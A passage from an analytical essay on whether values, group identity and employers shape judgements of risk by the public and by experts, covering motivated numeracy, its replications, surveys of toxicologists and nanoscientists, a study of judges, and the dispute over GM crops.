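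Suppose a bad climate policy would cost the refinery worker $10,000 over his lifetime, and there is a one in ten million chance that his opinion decides which policy the country adopts. His expected cost of being wrong is a tenth of a cent, and almost any friendship is worth more than that. Kahan thinks people unconsciously look for and credit information that supports their group's position, partly to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with people they depend on. He does not think they do this sum. People who are good with numbers and arguments are better equipped to find and defend such information, so Kahan expected the best reasoners to be the most divided. If everyone reasons this way, a country can fail to agree on facts even when agreeing would protect everyone.

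This calculation assumes that the worker counts only the costs to himself. If the policy would cost each of 300 million Americans $10,000 and he cared about them all equally, the expected cost of his error would be $300,000, and he would have a good reason to get the answer right. He could also keep his friends by saying what they want to hear while privately believing the evidence. Kahan's account therefore requires that people find it easier to believe what their group believes than to pretend, which is plausible but needs evidence. The argument is also about an ordinary citizen, whereas a regulator's or a leading scientist's belief may well affect the policy.

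### Judging the scientist by the conclusion

Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this directly in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They asked roughly 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend planned to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns, and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author was fictional, with a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only the book excerpt, which presented the risk as either high or low.

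When the climate scientist described the risk as high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with only 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same man with the same credentials played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. The researchers found similar divisions over nuclear waste and guns.

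If people recognise experts in this way, both sides can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them. Each side will remember the scientists who share its view and discount the others as not really experts. Telling them the scientific consensus may do little good, because they will judge the messenger in the same way.

### Do people who know more science agree more?

In a 2012 study by Kahan and his colleagues, Americans who knew more science were slightly less concerned about climate change (a correlation of −0.05), as were those with higher numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers (−0.09). A representative sample of 1,540 adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, then answered questions on basic science and fourteen mathematical word problems. Many scientists assume that people underrate climate change because they don't understand the evidence, but if so,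 concern should rise with science literacy and numeracy.

Worldview mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15, a gap of about one and a quarter standard deviations. Party loyalty does not fully explain this gap. The average member of each group was a political independent, with egalitarian communitarians leaning towards the Democrats and hierarchical individualists towards the Republicans. Yet the two groups were further apart than politics alone would predict for committed liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

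The gap Kahan found and Sjöberg's few per cent can both be right. Sjöberg's critique covers hazards in general, and political groups have taken no position on most of them, so by Kahan's own account values should have little effect there. Kahan was studying one of the most politicised risks in America. His comparison also leaves out everyone with a mixed score, such as egalitarian individualists, so it exaggerates how well values predict a randomly chosen person's opinion.

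The study is famous for finding that the division was wider among people with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill. The combined score for knowledge and skill had a correlation with concern about climate change of 0.08 among egalitarian communitarians and −0.12 among hierarchical individualists. The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way. The climate correlations are very weak. Squaring them shows that knowledge and skill account for about 0.6% of the variation in concern within the first group and 1.4% within the second.

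A survey also doesn't show why the best-informed people are furthest apart. They may be better at explaining away evidence they dislike, as Kahan thinks. They may also read more, mostly from sources on their own side, and so have seen more of the arguments for its position. Kahan and his colleagues presented their explanation as provisional and said experiments were needed to confirm it.

### One table, two labels

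In the experiment that followed, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it came from a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same. By swapping the column headings, the researchers could make the correct answer either that the cream or ban worked, or that it did harm. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the figures for a version in which the ban works:

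| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the percentages. Most people faced with such a table notice only that 223 is larger than 75, or that 223 is larger than 107, and conclude that the ban increased crime. But crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of the cities without one. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both comparisons give the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got it wrong.

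On the skin cream question, more numerate people did better. Only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy were correct, but 75% of the top tenth were. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did equally well. On the gun ban question, only 57% of the top tenth were correct, and whether people found the right answer depended on whether it suited their politics.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven answers right on the numeracy test with people who got three. The highly numerate were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fitted their politics than when it did not. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Higher numeracy raised liberals' chance of finding the correct answer by 32 points when the ban reduced crime, but by only 11 when it increased crime. For conservatives, the gains were 3 points when the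 ban reduced crime and 21 when it increased crime. Kahan and colleagues concluded that highly numerate people do the arithmetic only when the shortcut gives an unwelcome answer.

The division was 20 points larger among the highly numerate (45 versus 25), with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. This is weak evidence for the claim that reasoning skill makes people more partisan.

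### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Later researchers have mostly failed to find the extra division. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post questioning whether their study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters also replied to the claims of failure. Further failures followed, including Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They had many participants and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want.

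*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports a study designed to meet objections to earlier replications. It used a large probability sample, with people invited at random rather than drawn from volunteers for an online panel, and covered five contentious issues instead of one. More numerate Americans read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited their politics. This is strong evidence against the most striking part of Kahan's theory, that more numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning.

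Stagnaro and colleagues did find that people were more accurate when the table fit their politics, even after accounting for their prior beliefs. The bias in Kahan's experiment therefore seems real, though skill with numbers does not make it worse. But it does not always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a similar test on 1,114 people, with tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though these subjects were bitterly political in the United States.

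Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested ways to reduce this bias. Participants, who were 974 British adults in the first experiment, used a table of figures to judge whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. They did better when the correct conclusion fitted their ideology. When they saw the table again, instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

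That result suggests that much of the bias comes from people relying on their existing beliefs when a problem is hard and nothing depends on the answer. Kahan could reply that clear percentages leave less room for a convenient mistake, so even a person who wants to protect an identity has to accept the correct answer. Either way, a clear presentation seems to help, at least when a question has one correct answer. But for most questions about the risks of a new technology, there is no data table from which to calculate percentages.

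### Motive or prior belief?

Replicating the finding that partisans read the same data differently does not explain why they do. In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related criticism of the usual experiments. Researchers can randomly assign which table a person sees, but not the person's politics. Conservatives and liberals differ in identity, in what they already believe about guns, and in whom they trust, and any of these differences could produce the gap.

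Two people can judge the invented climate scientist differently even if neither cares what their friends would say. Suppose Gina thinks there is a 10% chance that climate change is a serious danger, and Hal thinks there is a 90% chance. Both know that four out of five scientists with such credentials are reliable, and that a reliable one is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one half the time. If the scientist says the danger is serious, Hal's confidence that he is reliable rises from 80% to 87%. Gina's falls to 59%, because she thinks he has probably made a mistake.

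| | Chance the danger is serious, before | Chance the scientist is reliable, after | Chance the danger is serious, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 10% | 59% | 34% |
| Hal | 90% | 87% | 98% |

So a difference in whom people accept as an expert does not prove that they are protecting an identity. Gina trusts the scientist less than she did, but his testimony has still more than tripled her estimate of the danger. Someone protecting an identity would discount the scientist and stay at 10%. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to record what people believe about the risk before and after they see the evidence. Kahan's experiments recorded only how people judged the evidence.

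Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, gave Americans imperfect but informative signals about the answers to partisan factual questions, then compared each person's final belief with the one that Bayes' rule would give from their starting belief. More analytical people's final beliefs were generally closer to the rule, with little sign that they strayed further from it in their party's favour.

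Prior beliefs may also have affected the results of the gun experiment by Kahan and his colleagues. An average person, whatever their politics, was 26 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when the data showed that the ban had increased crime than when they showed a decrease. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that many people of all outlooks already thought a ban would not work. If an ordinary expectation can change the results this much, it could also explain some of the gap between liberals and conservatives. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article, goes further and questions whether the effect would support Kahan's mechanism even if other researchers could reproduce it.

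A defender of Kahan can answer that group identity may have shaped Hal's and Gina's prior beliefs years before either of them met the scientist. Hal may be at 90% because he grew up among people who took climate change seriously, and Gina at 10% because she did not. This is quite likely true, but it is different from claiming that identity changes how people judge new evidence. People who inherit a starting belief from their community and then update it properly will still adjust their views in response to good evidence, unlike people who interpret each new piece to suit the group.

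### When opponents design the study together

Psychologists have also argued for decades about whether some political groups resist evidence more than others. One camp thinks conservatives are more rigid, another thinks all groups are about equally rigid, and a third thinks people at both extremes are more rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together members of all three camps in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together that they all accept as a fair test.

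The adversaries listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and discarded every one that any member thought flawed. This left one measure, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then tested statements and sources on 2,012 Americans, and kept as sources the organisations that left and right trusted about equally. This answers part of Druckman and McGrath's complaint, since neither side had much more reason than the other to distrust the source.

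In the main studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of each, and rated them again. The statements came in pairs. In one pair, the first statement was that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers assigned one statement from each pair at random. They recruited extra people from the far left and far right for the second study.

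On each topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7. In the second, they moved 14.7 and 12.8. These differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the overall estimate of the difference was half that. Extremism predicted slightly more resistance than conservatism did, but a person one standard deviation more extreme moved only 1.0 to 1.5 points less. Knowing only someone's place on the political spectrum, we could hardly predict how they would respond to evidence.

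The study has limits as a test of Kahan's theory. Its averages combine statements people liked with statements they disliked, and people may resist only the ones they dislike. Asking people to rate a claim again after they read it with evidence attached can also lead them to give the answer the researcher seems to want. About a fifth of participants in the first study moved away from the evidence, though some of them may have answered carelessly.

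The collaborators agreed about the size and direction of every effect but disagreed about what the effects meant. Bowes and colleagues write that people who think the political right is more rigid could fairly point to the consistency of the differences, while people who think left and right are equally rigid could fairly point to their small size. No one had withheld evidence, and the collaborators had agreed on the method beforehand, but they had chosen to leave open how large an effect would have to be to count.

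### What survives

There is solid evidence that cultural groups differ widely in how they judge a few politicised risks, and that on some subjects people read difficult data modestly more accurately when they welcome the answer. The claim that education and numerical skill make people better at defending their group's views rests on weak survey correlations and an experiment that others have mostly failed to reproduce. Identity-protective reasoning is still a reasonable guess about why the gaps exist, but differences in prior beliefs and trust would produce much of the same pattern.

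So a person's group may predict their view of a risk without being the reason they hold it. Learning that most of an opponent's colleagues share the opponent's view tells a critic very little about whether the opponent reasoned badly. Stronger evidence would be that the opponent accepts a method when they like the result and rejects it when they don't. The gun experiment was designed to detect this behavior, and did so best with a hard puzzle that participants had no particular reason to get right.

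Group identity might influence professionals less than these participants, because professionals spend years on the evidence instead of minutes and colleagues may expose their mistakes. But it might also influence them more, because their income and reputation can depend on a group's approval far more than the refinery worker's do.

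## Do experts' own values and employers affect their judgements of risk?

In surveys of scientists who work on nuclear power, chemicals and nanotechnology, a scientist's field, employer and politics all help predict how much danger they see. These associations are mostly weak, and a survey alone can rarely show what causes them.

### Biologists, physicists and nuclear waste

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government rated the nuclear risks higher than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations and private research laboratories.

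These differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But in a sample of a thousand, even fairly small differences can be significant, so significance doesn't measure how far apart the groups were. It is also unclear why the fields differed. Biologists learn what radiation does to living tissue and engineers learn how to contain it, so each group may have judged from the evidence it knew best. Or students who already worry about the environment may be more likely to choose biology.

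Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, drew on studies of several leadership groups, scientists and journalists. They proposed that certain elite groups' growing worry about new technologies partly stood in for ideological criticism of American society. If they are right, better safety data would do little to reassure someone whose main objection is to the companies that own the reactors.

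But a person who distrusts large companies also has an honest reason to expect more accidents, because those companies run the plants. That person's politics would raise p, the probability they give to the harm, without making them ignore any evidence. A correlation between ideology and fear of reactors fits both accounts. The correlation was also found among elites in general, and specialists may be different. Cohen and Lichter noted in 1983 that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy while public opposition grew. Those scientists presumably did not all share the same politics.

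### When the rats get cancer

Toxicologists are easier to compare with one another because they rely on one main method, dosing animals and extrapolating to people. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises their survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, published in full in 1992 (under Neil's earlier surname, Kraus). The residents tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous and to think even a small exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to cause harm, while the toxicologists paid far more attention to the dose.

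The toxicologists also disagreed with one another, partly depending on who employed them. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 and compared the results. They asked respondents whether they agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and whether they agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure the chemical will cause cancer in humans".

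| Employer | Animals reliably predict human reactions (Canada) | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 72% | 58% | 49% |
| Government | 68% | 56% | 53% |
| Industry | 68% | 42% | 22% |

Industry toxicologists seem to accept a method until it produces an unwelcome result. In Canada, they trusted animal studies about as much as everyone else did, but trusted them less when a study found cancer. In the United States, they were somewhat more confident in animal tests generally than other toxicologists were.

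The evidence that employers affect these judgements has weaknesses, though. All three Canadian expert groups agreed less with the statement about cancer than with the general one, by 12 or 13 points at universities and in government and by 26 points in industry. Among ordinary Canadians, agreement rose from 60% to 82%. A toxicologist can consistently accept the general statement and doubt the one about cancer, since a rat on a huge dose may develop tumours through a mechanism that people lack. The Canadian groups were also small, with 37 to 60 people in each. The 16-point gap between industry and universities has a margin of error of about 20 points, so on its own it could be chance. The larger American gap, in the same direction, makes the effect believable.

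Slovic and colleagues also compared toxicologists' values with how much risk they perceived. They averaged each toxicologist's ratings of 38 hazards, from cigarettes to nuclear power, into one score. Toxicologists with higher scores were more likely to agree that those in authority tend to abuse their power (a correlation of 0.25) and that treating people more equally would mean fewer problems (0.20). Each answer accounts for only about 4 to 6% of the variation in the scores. The pattern of such correlations was much the same among the public, so training had not removed the connection between outlook and perceived risk.

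The survey also asked toxicologists to judge real data on an unnamed "Chemical B", which American government scientists had given to male and female rats and mice. They saw a table of results and rated the strength of the evidence of cancer in each of the four groups. Only eight of the Canadians matched the conclusions an official expert panel had reached on all four. People with higher overall risk scores were slightly more likely to see evidence of cancer in the male rats (correlation 0.16).

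When Slovic and colleagues looked for the best predictors of who saw cancer across all four groups, they found that people who trusted authority saw more of it. On the general risk scores, by contrast, people who distrusted authority saw more danger. So values were linked to how people read hard data, but weakly and inconsistently. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that ideology and values influence scientists most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Inferring human cancer from a table about rats is close to that limit for many toxicologists.

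### From seeing a risk to wanting a rule

A scientist can think a technology is dangerous without wanting more regulation, like Chloe in the opening example, who doubted that the rule would work. In 2007 the University of Wisconsin's survey centre asked leading American nanoscientists, who make materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, about regulation. It wrote to 1,022 scientists who had written frequently cited papers, and 363 replied. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "academic nanotechnology research should be regulated", and did the same for commercial research. The two ratings together measured support for regulation.

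In a statistical model, gender, scientific field and social and economic values together accounted for 15.7% of the variation in scientists' support for regulation. Adding overall ratings of nanotechnology's risks and benefits accounted for another 6.8%, and then adding ratings of particular applications accounted for a further 9.4%. Economic conservatives supported regulation less, while social conservatism made no significant difference. Scientists who saw more risk wanted more regulation, but those who saw more benefit overall did not want less.

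The figures of 15.7 and 6.8 don't show that values matter more than twice as much as scientific judgement. The first block includes gender and field as well as politics, and a block entered first is credited with any effect it shares with later ones. If economic conservatives also see less risk, the model attributes that overlap to values. The researchers report that ideology still mattered after they controlled for perceived risks and benefits, but the coefficients they print are from before the later blocks were added, so they don't show how much of the ideological effect remained.

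Suppose a good deal of it did remain. Two nanoscientists then agree about the dangers but disagree about regulation, with the economic conservative opposing it. The researchers thought this might trouble people who rely on scientists for neutral advice. But an economic conservative may expect regulators to be clumsy, which lowers e, or expect rules to hold back more innovation, which raises C. Those are opinions about government and markets, which nanoscientists have no special knowledge of. One survey item came close to measuring w directly, by asking whether advancing nanotechnology quickly mattered more than protecting society from unknown risks. Scientists who said it did were less supportive of regulation, as the condition predicts for people with a low w.

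The lack of a general effect from expected benefits is harder to explain. A rule that delays a useful technology has a high C, so people who expect large benefits should be warier of rules. Among the nanoscientists, this held only in medicine, where those who expected more help in treating disease wanted less regulation. The researchers guessed that scientists think of regulation as protection for the public, so their views on it depend more on the harms they fear than on the benefits they hope for.

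*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian experts, grouped by job. Some developed nanomaterials, others studied whether the materials are harmful, and a third group worked in regulatory and other government agencies.

| Expert group | Benefits outweigh risks | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
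| Developers | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Health and safety scientists | 66% | 44% | 16% |
| Government scientists and regulators | 58% | 28% | 23% |

On a five-point scale, the developers' average was about two-thirds of a standard deviation more favourable than the regulators'. This difference is much larger than those between liberals and conservatives in the study of political rigidity. Still, most people in every group thought the benefits were greater. Part of the gap in the first column comes from regulators' reluctance to answer. Among those who gave an opinion, about 91% of developers, 79% of health and safety scientists and 75% of regulators thought the benefits were greater.

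### Judges who ignored their politics

All these studies measure values and judgements at the same time and look for a correlation. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) instead ran an experiment, giving two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

In one problem, a law forbade people to leave "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants who crossed illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who wanted something to drink. Who the defendants were has no bearing on whether a water container is debris. In the other problem, a police officer who had leaked information claimed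 not to know that the law forbade it, and the researchers varied whether the leak went to a pro-choice or an anti-abortion centre.

Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists thought the migrants' helpers had broken the law, but only 41% thought the construction workers had. Egalitarian communitarians showed the reverse pattern, with 52% finding a violation by the migrants' helpers and 74% by the construction workers. Kahan and colleagues then calculated how much more likely people in each group of participants were to find a violation when that verdict suited their cultural outlook.

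| Participants | Average effect of outlook, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges and lawyers mostly agreed, whatever their outlook. They convicted the officer and cleared the people who left the water. But they were about as divided as everyone else over climate change and legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects judgement inside a person's own field but not outside it. They compare a judge to a chess master, who has seen so many positions that the important features of a new one stand out. In the same way, an experienced judge focuses on the meaning of "debris" and hardly notices who left it.

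The result is impressive, partly because Kahan had argued for years that able reasoners are especially prone to bias. It doesn't rule out a small effect among judges, since the data favour no effect over a five-point effect by only about three to one. About 200 of the judges were volunteers who had attended judicial conferences, and volunteers may be unusually careful.

The main doubt about applying findings on judges to risk experts is whether their work is similar enough. Judges spend their careers learning to disregard who the parties are. In an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, judges' politics had no effect on whether they admitted evidence on the death penalty, but did affect whether they found the death penalty constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't count the second result as bias, because that part of the law asks for a moral judgement,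 and people with different morals will judge differently. Deciding whether a tumour is malignant is like deciding whether evidence is admissible, but deciding how much cancer a society should tolerate is much more like the constitutional question, and training in toxicology doesn't answer it.

The account of expertise that Kahan and colleagues adopt relies on people learning from their successes and failures, as chess masters and doctors do. A toxicologist who approves a trace of some chemical in drinking water will probably never learn whether it gave anyone cancer. Experts on AI catastrophe have no past cases to learn from, so it is doubtful that they can develop the same kind of trained judgement.

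### Why might an employer make a difference?

The judges experiment was about cultural outlook, so it can't explain why toxicologists in industry are less alarmed by a positive cancer test than toxicologists elsewhere. There are at least three possible reasons: people choose employers who suit their opinions, employers' interests affect their staff, or people in different jobs learn different things.

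Self-selection could produce the whole American gap without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical group of 200 new toxicologists, 90 think that cancer in animals reliably predicts cancer in humans and 110 doubt it. If industry hires 11 of the believers and 39 of the doubters, 22% of the industry group will be believers, compared with 53% of everyone else, which almost exactly matches the American figures. This only requires doubters to be about three times as likely as believers to take a job in industry, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

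Most people suspect that experts' interests affect their judgements, and this can happen without dishonesty. A company toxicologist sees up close the harm done by a false alarm, and a regulator sees the harm done by a missed danger, so they may come to demand different standards of proof. Asking scientists only who employs them would also miss some of their financial ties to industry. In the 2007 survey, only 6% of the nanoscientists worked in industry, but 27% had research grants from it.

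The third explanation is that the groups know different things. Slovic and colleagues found that industry toxicologists had more experience of testing products and working with humans, while academics worked more with animals and cells. They warned that their survey could not separate the effects of employer and experience. Companies may also hold data that outsiders have not seen. Even with identical data, people from different fields can notice different things. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* cites work by Chenel and colleagues, who found that natural scientists and engineers differed from scholars in the social sciences and humanities in how they understood particular nanomedicine innovations and which ones they considered acceptable.

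Researchers could tell these explanations apart by looking for the results on which they disagree.

| Test | Self-selection predicts | Interest predicts | Different evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question toxicologists before their first job and again five years later | The gap is there at the start | The gap opens later | The gap opens later |
| Show everyone the same results, and tell a random half that their own employer makes the chemical | Both halves judge alike | The half who think it is their employer's chemical see less danger | Both halves judge alike |
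| Show everyone all the data that any employer holds, then ask again | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap narrows |

It would also help to follow experts who change jobs, especially for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as the closure of a government laboratory. If their views shifted after such a move, self-selection could not be the reason. But a new job changes both the evidence they see and who pays them, so researchers would still need one of the other tests to tell which of these changed their views. Differences in training are the hardest to isolate, because experts trained to read results differently would still do so when given the same data.

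The survey by Beaudrie and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the effects of field and employer. More than 80% of the developers and nearly 90% of the health and safety scientists worked at universities, yet the developers were clearly more favourable to nanotechnology. Type of employer can't explain most of that gap, but field may, since 85% of the developers were purely physical scientists and most of the health and safety scientists came from biology, health or environmental science. The health and safety scientists and the regulators mostly shared a field but not a type of employer, and their average ratings did not differ significantly. This suggests that what people study matters more than whether they work for a university or a government. The sample included too few people from industry to show whether working there matters. Gender also complicates the comparison, because men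 made up 89% of the developers but only 60% of the health and safety scientists, and in the Canadian survey female toxicologists tended to see more risk than male ones.

Self-selection could explain even the finding about judges. Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference between law students and lawyers to training and experience, but students whose politics influence their legal reasoning may be less likely to stay in practice or become judges. Testing the same people in law school and again after ten years of practice would show whether their reasoning changes or whether those less influenced by politics are just more likely to stay.

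## Why did more research not settle the disputes over gene crops and climate policy?

Research on gene crops and climate change answered some questions, but people went on arguing about the others, and often about which question mattered. Scientists have studied both subjects for decades, yet governments still follow very different policies. This makes them good cases for checking whether experts disagree mainly because the evidence has gaps. If they did, their disputes would shrink as research accumulated.

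### Ecologists and molecular biologists

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly. Nearly all GM crops that farmers grow can survive a particular weedkiller, make their own insecticide, or both. For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists about releasing such crops into the environment. Each scientist sorted 36 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scale had room for one statement at each extreme and six in the middle, so nobody could rate every statement strongly.

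Kvakkestad and colleagues then grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways, and two groups made up 92% of the sample. The doubters were mildly negative about GM crops and stressed that nobody can predict their effects on ecosystems. The supporters were very positive and stressed that the crops are useful and pose no special risks.

| Scientists | Doubters | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
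| Ecologists | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists with only public funding | 7 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists with some GM-industry funding | 1 | 15 |
| Conventional plant breeders | 4 | 2 |
| Other fields | 6 | 1 |

All the ecologists had purely public funding, so funding can't explain why their views differed from those of the publicly funded molecular biologists, who split evenly. Discipline, or whatever leads people to choose their discipline, seems to matter a great deal.

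Employment may partly explain why industry funding appears just as influential. Ten of the 16 molecular biologists with industry funding were employees of GM companies, and four of the seven publicly funded doubters worked for a single foundation whose purpose was to be independent of industry. Among molecular biologists at universities, three of the ten with public funding were doubters, compared with one of the six with industry funding. These groups are too small for the difference to mean anything. Companies and foundations may recruit people who share their outlook, which could also explain the views of industry toxicologists.

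The two groups seldom took opposite sides on the same statement. The doubters agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risks, a statement the supporters placed near the middle. The supporters agreed most strongly that GM crops raise no different kind of environmental issue from conventional ones, which the doubters placed near the middle. Both groups gave the same lukewarm score to the idea that nature has value apart from human needs, so a moral view of nature doesn't seem to divide them. They did disagree over whether present knowledge is enough to judge environmental safety and whether to trust industry research.

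The sorting method partly creates this pattern, because a scientist who ranks predictability first has to place other statements nearer the middle. But the pattern still helps explain why more research didn't end the argument. An ecologist could accept everything a molecular biologist has learned about an inserted gene and still worry about what the plant will do in a field over twenty years.

### What the evidence on GM food settled

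The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, asked a committee of 20 people from different disciplines to review two decades of evidence. The committee heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public. Its report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no sign that the GM foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. The committee looked at the composition of the foods, feeding experiments, and the health of livestock before and after farmers switched to GM feed. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where people ate little of it. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or autism that would implicate GM food.

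The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems either. But it reported that many weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the weedkiller that most GM crops can survive, and that a cotton pest in India had become resistant to two of the engineered insecticides. Supporters might have been disappointed that American yields had not grown noticeably faster since farmers adopted the crops.

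A year earlier, Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015) had published *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement signed by more than 300 researchers, which said the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to show whether GM organisms are safe or unsafe. Hilbeck and colleagues objected that many feeding studies were short and that companies or their associates had done most of the reassuring ones. They added that no one had studied the health of people who eat GM food, or could trace who ate it in North America, because shops there did not label it. The plant scientist who blogs as kfolta (2015) replied in *We Declare No Consensus!* that the people behind the statement all held public views against the technology. Those views may be a reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't refute the claims.

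The committee conceded many of the same points, including that standard animal tests use too few animals to detect some real differences, that there were no long-term controlled studies of people, and that subtle effects could escape even careful scrutiny. It also refused to make sweeping statements about GM crops, much as Hilbeck and colleagues wanted regulators to judge each crop separately. The two groups disagreed about how much the available evidence could prove. The comparison between America and Europe is good evidence against a large effect on health, since a food that doubled the rate of a common cancer would probably have shown up. It is weak evidence against a small effect, which would be hidden by all the other differences in how Americans and Europeans live.

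They also meant different things by "safe". The committee asked whether a GM food on sale was riskier than the same food without the modification. Hilbeck and colleagues included effects that might take decades to appear, harm to insects that the crops were not meant to kill, and the weedkillers that farmers spray on the crops. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one of these weedkillers, glyphosate, as probably carcinogenic to humans, and the European Food Safety Authority then concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Only people who count the weedkiller as part of the crop have to take a side in that dispute.

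### Product, process and precaution

Regulators on different continents worked from overlapping studies. The National Academies compared the rules in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil, and found that all four begin by comparing a new plant with a conventional relative and use the same international guidelines. But they differ in what makes a plant subject to special rules. The EU and Brazil base their rules on the process, regulating plants because they were genetically engineered. Canada regulates plants that are novel and potentially harmful, however they were bred. The United States also officially judges the product rather than the process, although two of its agencies decide what to regulate partly by how breeders made the plant.

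Suppose two plants resist the same weedkiller because of the same small change in their DNA. One breeder made the change with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Another exposed thousands of plants to radiation or chemicals and used sequencing to find one with the right mutation. The risks appear similar, but the first plant counts as genetically engineered and the second as conventional. The committee concluded from cases like this that regulators should look at the product.

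A defender of process rules can answer that the method used to change a crop is a rough guide to how little anyone knows about the result. Hilbeck and colleagues cite an expert panel of the Royal Society of Canada, which held that regulators should expect a new gene to cause unanticipated changes until tests show otherwise. The committee replied that the size of a genetic change has little to do with its risk, and that laboratories can increasingly measure unintended changes directly. The committee's case seems convincing for small edits, but when a gene comes from a distant species, knowing the process may still help regulators until those measurements become routine.

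Europe's rules also apply the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict something before science has shown that it is harmful. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on GM organisms that 166 governments had ratified by 2015, follows the same principle, but the United States has not joined it. At the time, American developers notified the authorities of a new GM food voluntarily. So a 90-day feeding study that finds no harm might satisfy an American official and lead a European one to ask for a longer study. Both can read the results correctly and still disagree about which mistake to risk. Waiting also seems a smaller loss to someone who sees little benefit in the crops, and Kvakkestad's doubters had no strong opinion about the benefits.

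### Agreeing about warming, disagreeing about damage

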